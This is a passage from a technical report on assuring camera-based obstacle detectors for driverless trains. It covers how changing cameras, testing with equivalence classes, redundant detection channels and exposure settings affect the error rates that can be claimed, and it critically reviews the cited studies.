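The European Machine Vision Association's standard for measuring cameras, EMVA (2021), uses this formula with a small extra term for rounding to digital values. With read noise of 5 electrons, a pixel that collects 1,000 electrons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000/√1,025, or about 31. At a quarter of the exposure time, it collects 250 electrons and the ratio falls to 250/√275, or about 15. Fourfold gain restores the brightness but also multiplies the noise by four, so the ratio stays at about 15.

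Raising the gain can help a little in practice. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Spatially-Varying Gain and Binning* that most read noise enters after the amplifier, so higher gain makes it smaller relative to the signal. But even with no read noise, 250 electrons give a signal-to-noise ratio of only √250, or about 16. The benefit is greater in near darkness. At 10 electrons, removing the read noise would raise the ratio from 1.7 to 3.2.

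To see how this affects errors, suppose a very simple detector must classify a single pixel as coat, which yields 900 electrons on average, or background, which yields 1,000. With a cut-off at 950, it is wrong about 5.5% of the time. At a quarter of the exposure and four times the gain, the coat and the background have the same average brightness as before, but the detector is wrong about 22% of the time. The best cut-off is still close to 950, so retraining would hardly help. Real detectors do much better by combining many pixels, but they have few to combine when a person is far away.

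### A limit on the error after a change of camera

Ben-David and colleagues proved a general limit on the error of a model that sorts inputs into two classes:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

In this domain adaptation bound, S is the source domain (images from the old camera), T is the target domain (images from the new one), and h is the model. The model's error on the new camera is at most the sum of its error on the old camera, a term for the divergence between the two domains, and the combined error of the single model that does best on both cameras together.

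The divergence term, ½d, is based on how often two models with the same network design disagree on images from each camera. It is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair of models the design could produce. The term is unaffected by differences between the cameras that would not change how often any such pair disagrees.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on the two cameras that any single model of this type can achieve. Suppose a model has to decide from a person's height in pixels alone whether the person is within 40 m. For a 68-pixel person, the correct answer is yes on the camera with the shorter lens and no on the other. No single model can get both right, so λ is large if such cases are common. Supplying the focal length as an input removes the conflict. In the one-pixel example, λ is at least about 22%, because even the best model for the darker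 camera is wrong that often.

The bound follows from adding three inequalities. On the new camera, h's error rate is at most the best joint model's error rate plus the rate at which the two models disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than on the old camera. On the old camera, the models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates.

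A safety case can rarely use the result numerically. Estimating λ requires labelled images from the new camera, and a developer who has enough of them can measure the model's error directly. Computing the divergence requires searching over every pair of possible models, which is not feasible for neural networks. A partial search may miss the worst pair and give too low a figure.

Estimating the divergence from a finite sample also adds a term to the bound that grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is. With a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a neural network, and a million unlabelled images from each camera, this term alone is about 21. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound would be of no use to an assessor. It would not show that the model will fail either, because it is only an upper limit on the error.

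In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) reviewed 25 bounds of this kind and found that none of the original papers had calculated a complete value. They then calculated four bounds for networks that classified handwritten digits and chest X-rays. All four were above 1 until they used part of the training data to tighten the analysis, which made some of the bounds informative. However, the X-ray test was run under favourable conditions, because they had put a fifth of the target dataset into the source data, which a developer with no images from the new camera cannot do. These bounds also give false alarms the same weight as misses, which are more dangerous.

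A cleverer training method cannot remove the need for assumptions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves this with cases like the following, in which inputs lie along a line, with source inputs at odd positions and target inputs at even ones. Every source input is labelled "clear" and every target input "obstacle". The two sets are so finely interleaved that a simple model, which splits the line at one point, can barely separate them. Yet a model that learned "clear" from the source misses every obstacle in the target, and unlabelled target inputs would not reveal the problem.

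Labelled images from the new camera help, even in small numbers. Ben-David and colleagues also analysed training on a weighted mixture of source and target data. As the weight on the target data rises, the divergence and λ matter less, but random error grows if there are few target images. The best weight depends on how different the domains are and how many images each supplies. This supports training on borrowed data when the developer also has some data from the product's own camera.

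### When reweighting works

If two datasets contain the same kinds of images in different proportions, a developer can correct for the difference by weighting the images. Suppose the detector misses 1% of people by day and 5% at night, and it moves with the same camera to a railway where 40% of people appear at night instead of 10%. Each night image then gets a weight of 40/10 = 4, and each day image gets a weight of 60/90, or about 0.67. The weighted miss rate is 2.6%, which is the correct figure for the new railway. In general, the weight of an image is its probability in the target domain divided by its probability in the source domain.

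Importance weighting requires each image to have the same correct label in both domains, and every image that can occur in the target must also be possible in the source. A change of focal length breaks the first condition, because a person 68 pixels tall is 25 m away in one domain and 50 m away in the other. A change in noise can meet the second condition in theory, since a clean camera could by chance produce an image as noisy as one taken in the dark, but this is so improbable across a million pixels that the weights would be too large to use. If the dataset contains no night images, weighting its daylight images cannot show how a detector performs at night.

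Reweighting can also make a model worse. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues constructed pairs of tasks that look identical in the data available for training, but reweighting greatly improves the model on one task and badly damages it on the other. A developer needs labels from the target to tell which case applies.

### When one camera can imitate another

A developer can change the images instead of the weights, so that they look as if the new camera had taken them. Statisticians use Le Cam deficiency to describe how well this can work. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) explains it as how well someone who sees one source of information can imitate someone who sees another, with added randomness allowed. A deficiency of zero means perfect imitation. Deficiency can differ by direction, so images from one camera may be able to imitate those from another but not the reverse.

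In the noise example, the pixel with 1,000 electrons has noise of about 32. Dividing its value by four gives 250 with noise of 8, but a real exposure a quarter as long would have noise of 16.6. Adding random noise of about 14.5 makes up the difference, because the squares of independent noise levels add. Multiplying 250 by four gives 1,000 with noise of 66, and that pixel's value alone isn't enough to reduce the noise to 32. Averaging neighbouring pixels would reduce it but lose detail. A denoising network would fill in detail based on what scenes usually look like, and might smooth away a small, unusual obstacle.

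A developer should therefore prefer data from a camera that records more information than the product's camera. The noise calculation requires raw readings and the noise figures of both cameras, since later processing changes the noise and compression discards detail. Sometimes neither camera's images can fully reproduce the other's. RailGoerl24's wide lens covers far more of the scene than a 10-degree lens but records much less detail of distant people. Enlarging its images cannot restore that detail, and cropping cannot widen the narrow lens's view.

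In *Le Cam Distortion*, Akdemir (2025) tested conversion on small photographs of ten kinds of object. A classifier trained on clean images was right on 81% of clean images but only 17.5% of blurred and noisy ones. Training with simulated blur and noise raised accuracy on the degraded images to 26.5% and left accuracy on clean ones unchanged. CycleGAN, a method that learns to translate images in both directions, reached 34.7% on degraded images but reduced accuracy on clean ones to 46.3%. Akdemir considers simulation safer because it preserves performance on clean images. That advantage would matter little on a train that carries only the poorer camera, and both methods still scored far below 81% on degraded images.

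Converted images are weaker as test evidence than as training data. If no event differs in probability by more than ε between converted and real images of the same scenes, the model's error rates on the two also differ by at most ε. To support a miss rate of 0.1%, a developer would need an ε well below 0.001. Akdemir can only estimate ε with a substitute measure, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that measure is. Testing on real recordings from the new camera avoids the need for this estimate.

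## Equivalence classes: groups of images that a network treats alike

A developer with recordings from the right camera still has to decide which images to test, and how many. Nobody can test every possible image, because even a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image with 256 possible values per pixel can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms. Software testers handle this problem by dividing inputs into equivalence classes, groups that they expect the program to treat alike, and testing a few members of each.

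Suppose a braking program follows one rule below 40 km/h and another at 40 km/h and above. A tester can try 20 km/h, 80 km/h and a few speeds close to 40. A correct result at 20 is good evidence about 21, because the program applies the same rule to both, and the tester can read that rule in the code.

Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, lists equivalence classes among its methods for choosing test cases. Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, note that ISO/TR 4804, a guideline for the safety of automated driving, also lists them as a way to avoid excessive testing. They add that the guideline does not define the classes mathematically, so a tester who follows it has no guarantee that the members of a class behave alike.

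That guarantee is hard to get for a neural network. A tester might put all images of a pedestrian at night into one group, but the network may find people under street lamps and miss those in dark coats. Its errors might also depend on the camera's gain, in which case some night images belong in the same group as images from a tunnel at midday. Peleska and colleagues warn that networks do not necessarily reach their results the way people do, so a set of obstacles that looks varied to a person may not be varied for the network.

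### Groups that people choose and tests correct

Cheng and Yan keep groups defined by humans, but treat it as a belief that the network handles all images in a group alike. The tester chooses categories, such as time of day (day or night) and vehicle ahead (present or absent). Every image has exactly one value in each category, and images with the same values form a group. The belief holds as long as all tested images in a group get the same verdict, for example if the detector is right on all of them or wrong on all of them.

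A vehicle on the road then photographs a white truck in heavy snow, and the detector misses it. If the detector is at fault, engineers repair it. If they decide the groups were too coarse, they can split an existing value, such as by separating white vehicles from others, or add a category, such as whether there is snow.

Cheng and Yan prove that a suitable new category always restores consistency, since it can separate the new image from all the old ones. This is also a weakness, because a tester could give every failure its own category and make every group consistent without improving the detector. For a safety case, splitting off the snow images is useful only if the developer then acts on them, for example by collecting more or by excluding heavy snow from the operational design domain (ODD).

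The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of categories. With 50 categories of two values each, covering every combination takes at least 2⁵⁰ tests, or about a quadrillion. Cheng and Yan therefore cover only the combinations of values within each pair of categories, which takes at most 4,900 tests. Adding a 51st category requires at most 200 more. Pairwise tests can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a white truck, snow and a long exposure.

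A tester could treat the camera, the gain or the codec as a separate category. If the detector succeeded on one camera's images and failed on otherwise matching images from another, the two cameras would belong in different groups. Tests could then check part of the provenance record.

### Groups that the network defines

Gleirscher and colleagues, and the longer report by Peleska and colleagues, derive the groups from the trained network instead. Both build on a geometric analysis of neural networks by Benfenati and Marta. They write the network as a chain of maps:

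M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → … → Mₙ

M₀ is the set of all possible input images. Each arrow is one processing step, such as a filter that computes weighted sums over small patches or a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The sets in between contain the intermediate results, and Mₙ contains the final outputs. Carrying out all the steps in order gives a single function, Λ, from images to outputs.

In the longer report, the network first produces a probability for each type of obstacle and one for a clear track. The largest probability determines the answer. To turn this into a single number for a given answer j, the report adds up how far the other probabilities exceed that of j:

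Λʲ = Σᵢ max(0, pᵢ − pⱼ)

If the probabilities are 0.5 for a person, 0.3 for a car and 0.2 for a clear track, the score for "clear" is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The score for "person" is 0 because no other probability exceeds 0.5. A score of zero for j therefore means that j is the network's answer.

The distance between two images x and y is then |Λ(x) − Λ(y)|, the absolute difference between their scores. Two images that look completely different can be at distance zero. A null curve is a path through the space of images along which the score never changes. Two images belong to the same equivalence class if a null curve joins them.

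A network with two input pixels, a and b, shows why the path matters. Suppose it reports an obstacle when their values differ by at least 0.5, as they might where a coat meets its background. Its score for "obstacle" is max(0, 0.5 − |a − b|).

- The images (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) both score 0, and so does every image on the straight line between them. They are in the same class.
- The image (0.1, 0.9) also scores 0. But any path to it from (0.9, 0.1) has to cross a point where a equals b, and there the score is 0.5. It is in another class.

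The network gives the same result for a light coat on a dark background and a dark coat on a light one, but the two kinds of image form separate regions. Peleska and colleagues call the set of all images with the same result a classification cluster, which can contain several equivalence classes.

To find null curves, Gleirscher and colleagues replace the sharp corner of the ReLU with a smooth approximation and use Riemannian geometry, the mathematics of distances on curved surfaces. The longer report uses only ordinary calculus. The gradient of Λ gives the direction in which the score changes fastest, so a very small step at right angles to it leaves the score unchanged. Where the ReLU has no derivative, the report sets the derivative to zero and proves that the method still works.

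The calculation is even simpler inside a region where the network's answer is constant. The score is zero throughout the region, so any straight line that stays inside it is a null curve. The report treats chains of these lines as a good approximation to all null curves. A straight line between two photographs is a cross-fade, in which one gradually dissolves into the other.

*A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (2024), a later paper in the series that Benfenati and Marta began, uses a stricter definition, in which a class contains images that the network assigns to the same digit with the same probability. Two real photographs will almost never produce exactly the same probability, so nearly every test image would be in a class of its own. With the looser definition in Peleska and colleagues' report, researchers can count how often images fall into each class.

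### Classes whose members are all missed obstacles

The network answers "clear" both when the track is clear and when it misses an obstacle, so Peleska and colleagues also use the human label. This gives five types of cluster, each of which can contain several classes.

| Type | Network's answer | Label | Effect on the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| True negatives | Clear | Clear | Continues correctly |
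| False negatives | Clear | Obstacle | May hit the obstacle |
| True positives | Correct type of obstacle | Obstacle | Brakes correctly |
| False positives | Obstacle | Clear | Stops needlessly |
| Wrong type | Another type of obstacle | Obstacle | Brakes correctly |

By this definition, if one image in a class is a missed obstacle, so are all the others. This does not save any testing, because a tester can only tell that a new image belongs to the class by running the network on it and checking the label, which is the test itself. In the braking program, by contrast, the tester knew that 21 km/h belonged with 20 km/h before running anything.

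Labels cause a further difficulty. Two images share a class only if the result stays correct, or stays wrong, all along the path between them. Software can compute the network's answer at every step of a cross-fade, but a person has to decide when a pedestrian fading into an empty track stops being an obstacle, and no camera will ever take such a picture. The path could also run through images that look like noise, so a class may join two kinds of photograph that have nothing in common except the answer.

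A network can give the same answer to two images for different reasons. A class of true positives could include one image in which the network responds to a person's legs and another in which it responds to the camera's noise pattern. Under UL 4600, as Peleska and colleagues apply it, a correct answer is an error if the network reached it for the wrong reason, such as recognising a hat only because there is a face under it.

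### What the method found on handwritten digits

When Peleska and colleagues wrote their report in 2023, no public database of railway obstacles existed. They instead used MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and treated the digits 0, 1 and 2 as three types of obstacle and 3 to 9 as a clear track. Their network had one 3×3 filter, a step that kept the largest value in each 2×2 block, and two further layers, with about 26,000 adjustable numbers in total.

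A program went through the 60,000 training images and tried to link each one to an image it had already placed. It found five classes: one each for the digits 0 and 2, two for the digit 1, and one for the clear track. Twelve images did not fit because the network had misclassified them. Six were missed obstacles, five were false alarms, and one was an obstacle assigned the wrong type. The search can split a single class in two, so the two classes for the digit 1 may be one, although such splits are reportedly rare.

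Five classes for 60,000 images is a very coarse division. Nearly all the zeros fall into a single class, so covering that class with one zero tests very little. The report argues that its method ensures tests cover the network's internal structure, but reaching a large region once does not exercise every neuron that helps form it. Cheng and Yan also point to findings that cast doubt on the usefulness of structural coverage measures for neural networks.

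The error rates are more informative than the number of classes. Peleska and colleagues give the rate of missed obstacles in training as 0.1%, but 6 out of 60,000 images is 0.01%. On the 10,000 test images, the network made 52 critical errors, or 0.52%. Only about 3,150 of those images, the zeros, ones and twos, represented obstacles, and the rest represented a "clear track". The network therefore missed about 1.7% of obstacles in the test set, compared with 0.03% in the training set. A tester who estimated the frequency of missed-obstacle classes from the training images, as the method initially does, would start from a figure about 50 times too low.

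The report concludes that the network is suitable for a sensor system on an autonomous freight train, but the evidence does not support this because the network has never processed a picture of a railway. The experiment shows that the calculation works on a small network. Sorting the 41,377 clear-track images took about three hours and 20 minutes. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has nearly 8,000 times as many input values as a digit image, and a practical detector has far more weights. Peleska and colleagues expect the method to remain fast enough, and planned to try it next on OSDaR23 with larger networks. The 2024 paper in Benfenati and Marta's series also used the handwritten digits.

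### How many images it takes to meet every class

Suppose the classes are known, and a tester draws images at random until every class has appeared. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after someone who buys packets until they own every card in a set. If class i turns up with probability pᵢ per draw, the average number of draws is

E(X) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx

This formula comes from treating draws as arriving at random, on average one per second. By time x, class i has appeared with probability 1 − e^(−pᵢx). The product is the probability that all the classes have appeared, so the square bracket is the probability that the tester is still waiting. Adding up that probability over all times gives the average wait.

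If ten classes are equally likely, a tester needs about 29 draws on average to draw every class at least once. If one of the ten has a probability of 0.001 instead, the average rises to about 1,000, nearly all because of the wait for that class. To be 95% sure of drawing it, the tester needs about 3,000 draws. The rarest classes therefore determine the size of the test. On a railway, these could include the fallen trees and other unusual obstacles that worry safety engineers most.

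Peleska and colleagues worked through an invented example on a more realistic scale. It has ten types of obstacle, with at most two present at once, which gives 55 combinations. They assumed three classes of missed obstacles and three of false alarms for each combination, or 330 classes in all. They also assumed that 2% of images lead to missed obstacles and 2% to false alarms, so each class has a probability of about 0.00012. The formula then gives an average of 52,617 draws.

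A batch of exactly that size would still miss at least one class about 43% of the time. The report uses the average only as a starting point and increases the batch to 90,000 images, which covered every class in all its simulations. Five such batches contain 450,000 images. The simulated miss rate was 2.0%, with an upper confidence limit of 2.09%. If the assumptions hold, a limit calculated this way will be too low in one case in a thousand.

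In this example, half of the images show a clear track, so 2.09% of all images corresponds to about 4.2% of the images with an obstacle. A train operator needs the second percentage, because a collision can happen only when there is an obstacle.

For this estimate, the report adds the frequencies of all the classes of missed obstacles, which gives the same number as counting missed obstacles and ignoring the classes. An ordinary confidence limit for 2% misses in 450,000 images is 2.06%, slightly better than the limit from the five batches. Peleska and colleagues also describe the simple count and calculate that it would need about 368,000 obstacle images for a margin of 0.1 percentage points.

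Gleirscher and colleagues prefer the classes to the simple count because they doubt that images chosen by people are independent samples. This is a sound objection to picking images by hand, but the coupon collector test also requires independent samples. They explicitly assume a large database and a random selection mechanism that provides such samples. With that mechanism, the simple count is also valid.

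### Estimating what the test has not found

The classes are meant to help determine whether the network has a blind spot that no test image has revealed. Gleirscher and colleagues suppose that an undiscovered class exists and appears with probability p. They scale down the other probabilities to make room for it, calculate how many test runs would almost certainly reveal it, and carry them out. If nothing new appears, they conclude that the list of classes is complete.

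That conclusion is too broad, because the test can only rule out a class with a probability of at least p. The longer report instead estimates the largest probability that an undiscovered class could plausibly have. In its simulation, a class with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appeared in every batch of 90,000, but a class with a probability of 1 in 100,000 was missing from one of the five batches. Peleska and colleagues take 1 in 100,000 as the upper limit and count every image in the undiscovered class as a missed obstacle, to be safe.

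A direct calculation gives a similar result. All 450,000 draws would miss a class with a probability of 1 in 100,000 about 1.1% of the time. At the report's confidence level of 99.9%, the upper limit on an undiscovered class's probability is about 1.5 in 100,000. The same limit applies to the combined probability of all undiscovered classes, even if there are many tiny ones, provided that the tester fixes the list of known classes before drawing the images.

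All of this depends on the images being independent draws. At 25 frames per second, five hours of video contain 450,000 frames, but a recording from one evening shows perhaps a few hundred different situations. RAIL-BENCH, the rail benchmark described earlier, has only 2,500 images. Peleska and colleagues expect that developers will need to rely heavily on augmentation, which means adding altered copies of existing images. A developer could reach 450,000 images by making 450 versions of each of 1,000 photographs, but a type of obstacle absent from the originals may still be absent from the copies.

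### Why the source of the test images matters

The probabilities in the coupon collector formula describe a particular stream of images. They apply to a train only if the images are drawn from those the train's own camera will deliver, after the same processing and compression. Neither paper states this explicitly, but it follows from the method.

Suppose a network misses people who are less than ten pixels tall. In images borrowed from cars, this class might account for one image in a million, and a sample of 450,000 images would include none of them about 64% of the time. The tester would then report that undiscovered classes account for at most 1.5 images in 100,000. On a train, where the network has to detect people a kilometre ahead, the same class might account for one image in a hundred. The reported limit, though correct for the cars, would be too low for the train by a factor of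 several hundred.

Changing the camera affects the classes differently from changing the network. If the developer replaces only the camera, the network still produces the same output for the same pixel values, so the regions don't change. However, images fall into those regions at different rates, and some may fall into regions that no earlier image reached, so the developer has to estimate the probabilities again.

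Retraining a network changes its equivalence classes. When too many test images fit none of the known classes, Gleirscher and colleagues retrain the network with additional images, determine a new set of classes, and repeat the verification runs. Fine-tuning on images from a new camera would also change the classes. A developer who has tested one version of a network on 450,000 images therefore cannot carry its list of classes over to the next version, but can reuse any of those images that were not used for the retraining.

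### Redundant channels

An error rate of a few per cent is far too high for a single detector on a driverless train, so Gleirscher and colleagues combine several. Their basic module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. One channel uses a neural network. The other preferably uses image processing without machine learning, although a differently trained network is also acceptable. A voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. The module misses an obstacle only if both channels miss it or, rarely, if the voter fails.

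For the conventional channel, the paper uses the original kind of equivalence class, which groups images that take the same path through the program's code.

In 2023, Gleirscher and colleagues judged that neither kind of image processing had an error rate below 2%, and they used 4% in their example. If the errors are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle with a probability of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. They also assumed that a train meets an obstacle, or receives degraded images, twice in 24 hours, so a single module would fail about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. They print 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not match their inputs, but the longer report gives the correct value.

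Three such modules, with an emergency stop whenever they disagree, reach

(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This rate is about 300 times lower than the limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, or one failure in ten million hours. With two modules, the rate would be 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, about twice the limit.

The drawback is many false alarms. If each of the six channels raised a false alarm on 2% of clear images, independently of the others, at least one channel would do so on 11% of them. Peleska and colleagues suggest that with better training, agreement between two modules out of three might be enough, which would reduce needless stops.

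### When the channels fail together

Multiplying the error rates is valid only if the channels fail independently. Suppose two channels each fail once in 1,000 images. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million images. If a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that affects both, they fail together about once in 10,000 images, 100 times as often as if they were independent.

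The design with six channels is even more sensitive. To stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour with two encounters a day, the six channels together may miss at most 1.2 obstacles in a million. Each channel alone misses 40,000 in a million, so the train would exceed the limit if more than about one in 33,000 of a channel's misses came from a cause that made all six miss. If a tenth of them did, the hazard rate would be about 3,300 times the limit.

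Shared training data can be such a cause. Two networks that have never trained on a fallen tree may both miss one, even if their designs have little in common. For example, Bätz and colleagues trained three different networks on RailSem19, with the same gap in the labels, and all three performed very badly at marking plants on the track.

Separate cameras do not remove this problem, because the gap is in the networks' training data. Giving each channel its own dataset for the last stage of training is not enough either. If both networks start from weights trained on COCO, they share more than 100,000 photographs and the labelling rules for them. A conventional channel avoids shared training data, although its engineers may have tuned it on the same recordings.

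Both papers acknowledge that the European railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a protection only against random hardware faults, not against errors that come from imperfect training.

### Does looking at different pixels prove independence?

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether the two channels in a module miss obstacles independently. For each test image, an algorithm marks the pixels that were essential to each channel's result, producing one map per channel. A chi-squared test, a standard check for association between two variables, then compares the maps over many images. If the test finds a dependence, the developer retrains the network with a different dataset or changes its structure. If it finds none, they conclude that the misses are independent and multiply the channels' error rates.

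Independent pixel maps do not imply independent errors, because a pixel map records which pixels a channel relied on but not the channel's output. One channel might rely on a person's head and the other on the legs, and both could fail when the whole person is underexposed.

Difficult scenes can correlate the channels' errors even when the channels have nothing in common. Suppose 1% of images are hard, perhaps because of low sun, and each channel misses 10% of the hard images and none of the others. Each channel then fails on one in 1,000 images. If the errors were independent across all images, both channels would fail together on one in a million. If they are independent only within the hard images, both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of all images, or one in 10,000. The authors consider fog, snow and sandstorms, and expect at least one channel to detect the degraded images and stop the train.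 That protects against obviously unusable images, but less so against scenes that are merely difficult.

The test may also reject good channels. Two working detectors should both find their evidence where the person is standing. Because that position varies between images, the maps of two accurate channels would be strongly associated. A developer who retrained until the association disappeared might make one of the channels worse.

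Counting joint misses would be more direct. The developer runs both channels on the same labelled obstacle images, none of them used to train either channel, and compares the number that both miss with the number expected by chance. If each channel misses 4% of 10,000 independent images, channels that fail independently would both miss about 16. If a tenth of each channel's misses had a shared cause, both would miss about 53, a difference that is easy to detect.

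This count becomes impractical for all six channels together. To show with 95% confidence that they jointly miss fewer than 1.2 obstacles in a million, the developer would need about 2.5 million independent encounters with no joint miss. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each with two encounters a day, would take more than three years to collect them. Before approval, the assessor therefore has to rely partly on evidence that the channels share few causes of failure. Provenance records can provide some of this evidence if they list the images, starting weights, labelling rules and cameras used for each channel.

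## Laboratory tests of exposure, gain and lighting

To measure how much a model depends on camera settings, researchers photograph the same scene many times, changing only the settings and the light, and run the model on every photograph. Because the scene stays fixed, any change in the score comes from the settings or the light. An ordinary dataset cannot isolate the effect of the settings, because people use long exposures and high gain mostly indoors and at night, and those scenes also contain different objects.

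Even with eight exposure times, eight gains and seven light levels, testing every combination takes 448 photographs of each scene, so researchers have to balance the number of settings against the number of scenes.

### Why automatic exposure failed in the first study

In *On Sensor Bias in Experimental Methods*, Andreopoulos and Tsotsos (2012) tested feature detectors, which are hand-written programs that pick out distinctive points or regions for other software to match. They took images under changing light with two cameras, using 64 combinations of exposure time and gain on each. For each scene, they chose one reference image and measured how well each detector found the same features in the other images.

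In a later summary, Tsotsos and colleagues report that each program worked well only within its own range of settings. They attribute some of the worst results to automatic exposure and gain, which relied on the image's average brightness.

*JOCA* describes a simple controller of this type. It divides half the maximum pixel value by the image's average, then multiplies both exposure time and gain by the square root of this ratio. If the average is an eighth of the maximum, the ratio is 4 and the controller doubles both settings.

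The controller ignores which part of the image matters. Suppose snow fills 90% of the frame, a dark coat fills the rest, and the snow reflects nine times as much light as the coat. When the average brightness reaches half the sensor's maximum, the snow is at 55% of the maximum and the coat is at 6%, where noise easily hides detail. With a pale coat against a dark background, the controller can push the coat's brightness past the maximum.

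Because the feature detectors were not trained on data, Wu and Tsotsos repeated the test with four trained object detectors in *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms* (2017). They took 2,240 photographs of a bicycle, a bottle, a chair, a potted plant and a television monitor, using eight exposure times and eight gains.

The paper reports seven light levels but lists only six: 50, 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200 lux (the unit for light falling on a surface). Seven must be correct, because 5 × 7 × 64 is 2,240, while six levels would give 1,920. The missing level is probably 100 lux, because the listed levels double at each step except from 50 to 200.

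Two of the detectors, DPM and BoW, used hand-designed features, and the other two, R-CNN and SPP-net, were neural networks. All four worked in only part of the grid. They worked best with short exposures and low gain in bright light, and with long exposures and high gain in dim light. DPM worked over the widest range.

The individual scores are noisy because each combination of light, exposure and gain has only five images, one per object. At 800 lux, DPM reached its best score of 0.82 at 13 of the 64 settings, some of them far from the rest. Wu and Tsotsos suggest that an uneven mix of camera settings in the training photographs caused these outliers, but with only five images per setting, they could also be due to chance. The tests also include few very short exposures. The exposure times are evenly spaced, about 3 ms apart, so the first step multiplies the exposure by nearly 200 and the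 last by less than 1.2.

Wu and Tsotsos then built a controller that measures the room light and looks up the settings that worked best for each detector in earlier tests. One version raised mAP from 0.48 to 0.57 for DPM, from 0.38 to 0.51 for BoW and from 0.63 to 0.69 for SPP-net, while R-CNN fell from 0.61 to 0.60. The paper's text lists R-CNN instead of SPP-net among the three detectors that improved, contradicting the results table.

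### Photographs that look the same

In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) extended the design to 100 tabletop scenes, each with two to five objects of one kind, such as cups or laptops. They photographed the scenes using 630 combinations of exposure time, ISO and aperture at 1,000 lux, roughly an overcast day, and at 10 lux, roughly twilight. After discarding photographs that were almost entirely black or white, they ran 52 models on the remaining 37,558, about 376 per scene.

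Although the laboratory scenes were simple, most image classifiers scored well below their results on ImageNet, the standard collection of web photographs. They did best within two stops of the ideal exposure, where a stop is a doubling or halving of the light. Classifiers did worse on very dark images than on very bright ones, and the opposite was true of object detectors.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos also grouped photographs of the same scene that were taken with different camera settings but had the same brightness, and checked whether a model gave consistent results within each group. The images in a group looked nearly identical, and the objects did not move, so longer exposures caused no motion blur.

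They counted a group as inconsistent if the standard deviation of the results exceeded their mean. If a classifier gets a share p of the images right, that ratio is

√((1 − p) / p)

which is above 1 only when p is below one half. A group in which a third of the answers are wrong therefore does not count. Even by this lenient measure, the five best classifiers were inconsistent on nearly 10% of the groups. For object detectors, most of the variation came from false negatives.

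This is a problem for an assessor who approves a camera by how its images look. A firmware update could make automatic exposure favour higher gain and shorter exposures while keeping brightness the same. The images would look much the same to an engineer, but the detector might miss different objects.

People's accuracy was a poor predictor of which images the models could use. In a separate test, 43 people named or counted the objects in images shown for a fifth of a second each. They were 89% accurate on well-exposed images, compared with 80% for the best model that answers questions about images. On very dark images, people did no better than chance, while some models still answered correctly.

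### Choosing settings for the model

Setting up real scenes takes time, so Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, photographed a screen instead. In a dark room, they displayed 2,000 pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes, first with the ceiling lamps on and then with them off. They photographed half of the pictures with 64 manual camera settings and the other half, reserved for testing, with 27. They also took five shots of each picture with automatic settings in each lighting condition. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 images, each cropped to the displayed picture.

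ResNet-50, a standard classifier, recognised 86.3% of the original test pictures but only 32.2% when they were rephotographed with automatic exposure. With the best of the 27 manual settings, it recognised 80.1%. DINOv2-g, a much larger model, fell from 94.7% to 84.3% with automatic exposure and reached 94.2% with the best manual setting. Some of the photographs that worked best looked far too bright to people.

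Fine-tuning ResNet-50 with some recaptured images also raised its accuracy on the test recaptures, from 49.6% to 55.8%. Adding strong artificial distortions to ordinary training images improved accuracy on digitally distorted pictures but slightly reduced it on the recaptures, which evidently contained variation that the artificial distortions lacked. However, the training and test recaptures came from the same camera, screen and room, so the model may partly have learned the characteristics of that setup.

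For ImageNet-ES-Diverse, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) photographed prints of 1,000 pictures, because a screen, unlike most obstacles, emits its own light. As they describe in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, they photographed each print under six lighting arrangements, with 27 manual settings and five automatic shots in each, producing 192,000 images.

They used both datasets to test Lens, a method that chooses camera settings to suit the model instead of the human eye:

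1. The camera photographs the scene with several candidate settings.
2. The model classifies each photograph. Its confidence is the highest probability it assigns to any class.
3. Lens keeps the photograph with the highest confidence.

Lens needs no labels or retraining. Compared with automatic exposure, it raised average accuracy across 12 models from 59.8% to 85.6% on ImageNet-ES and from 34.2% to 59.8% on ImageNet-ES-Diverse. Choosing the best setting for each image and model in hindsight would have given 95.4% and 77.3%, respectively.

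Using one fixed setting for every picture could achieve much of the gain. On ImageNet-ES, the best single setting for ResNet-50 gave 80.1%, slightly above Lens's 78.6%. A single setting also beat Lens for all 11 models that appear in both papers, although the comparison favours the single setting because the researchers picked it using the test results. Adapting the setting mattered more when the type of scene changed. One setting chosen for screens and prints together averaged only 73.4% on the screen images.

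Lens took 2.41 seconds to capture all 27 candidates, during which a train at 100 km/h travels 67 m. A faster version, which used the 18 quickest settings, took 0.16 seconds. The paper's claim that the faster versions maintain accuracy holds only for the screen images. On the prints, the accuracy of one small model, EfficientNet-B0, fell from 39.6% to 31.4%.

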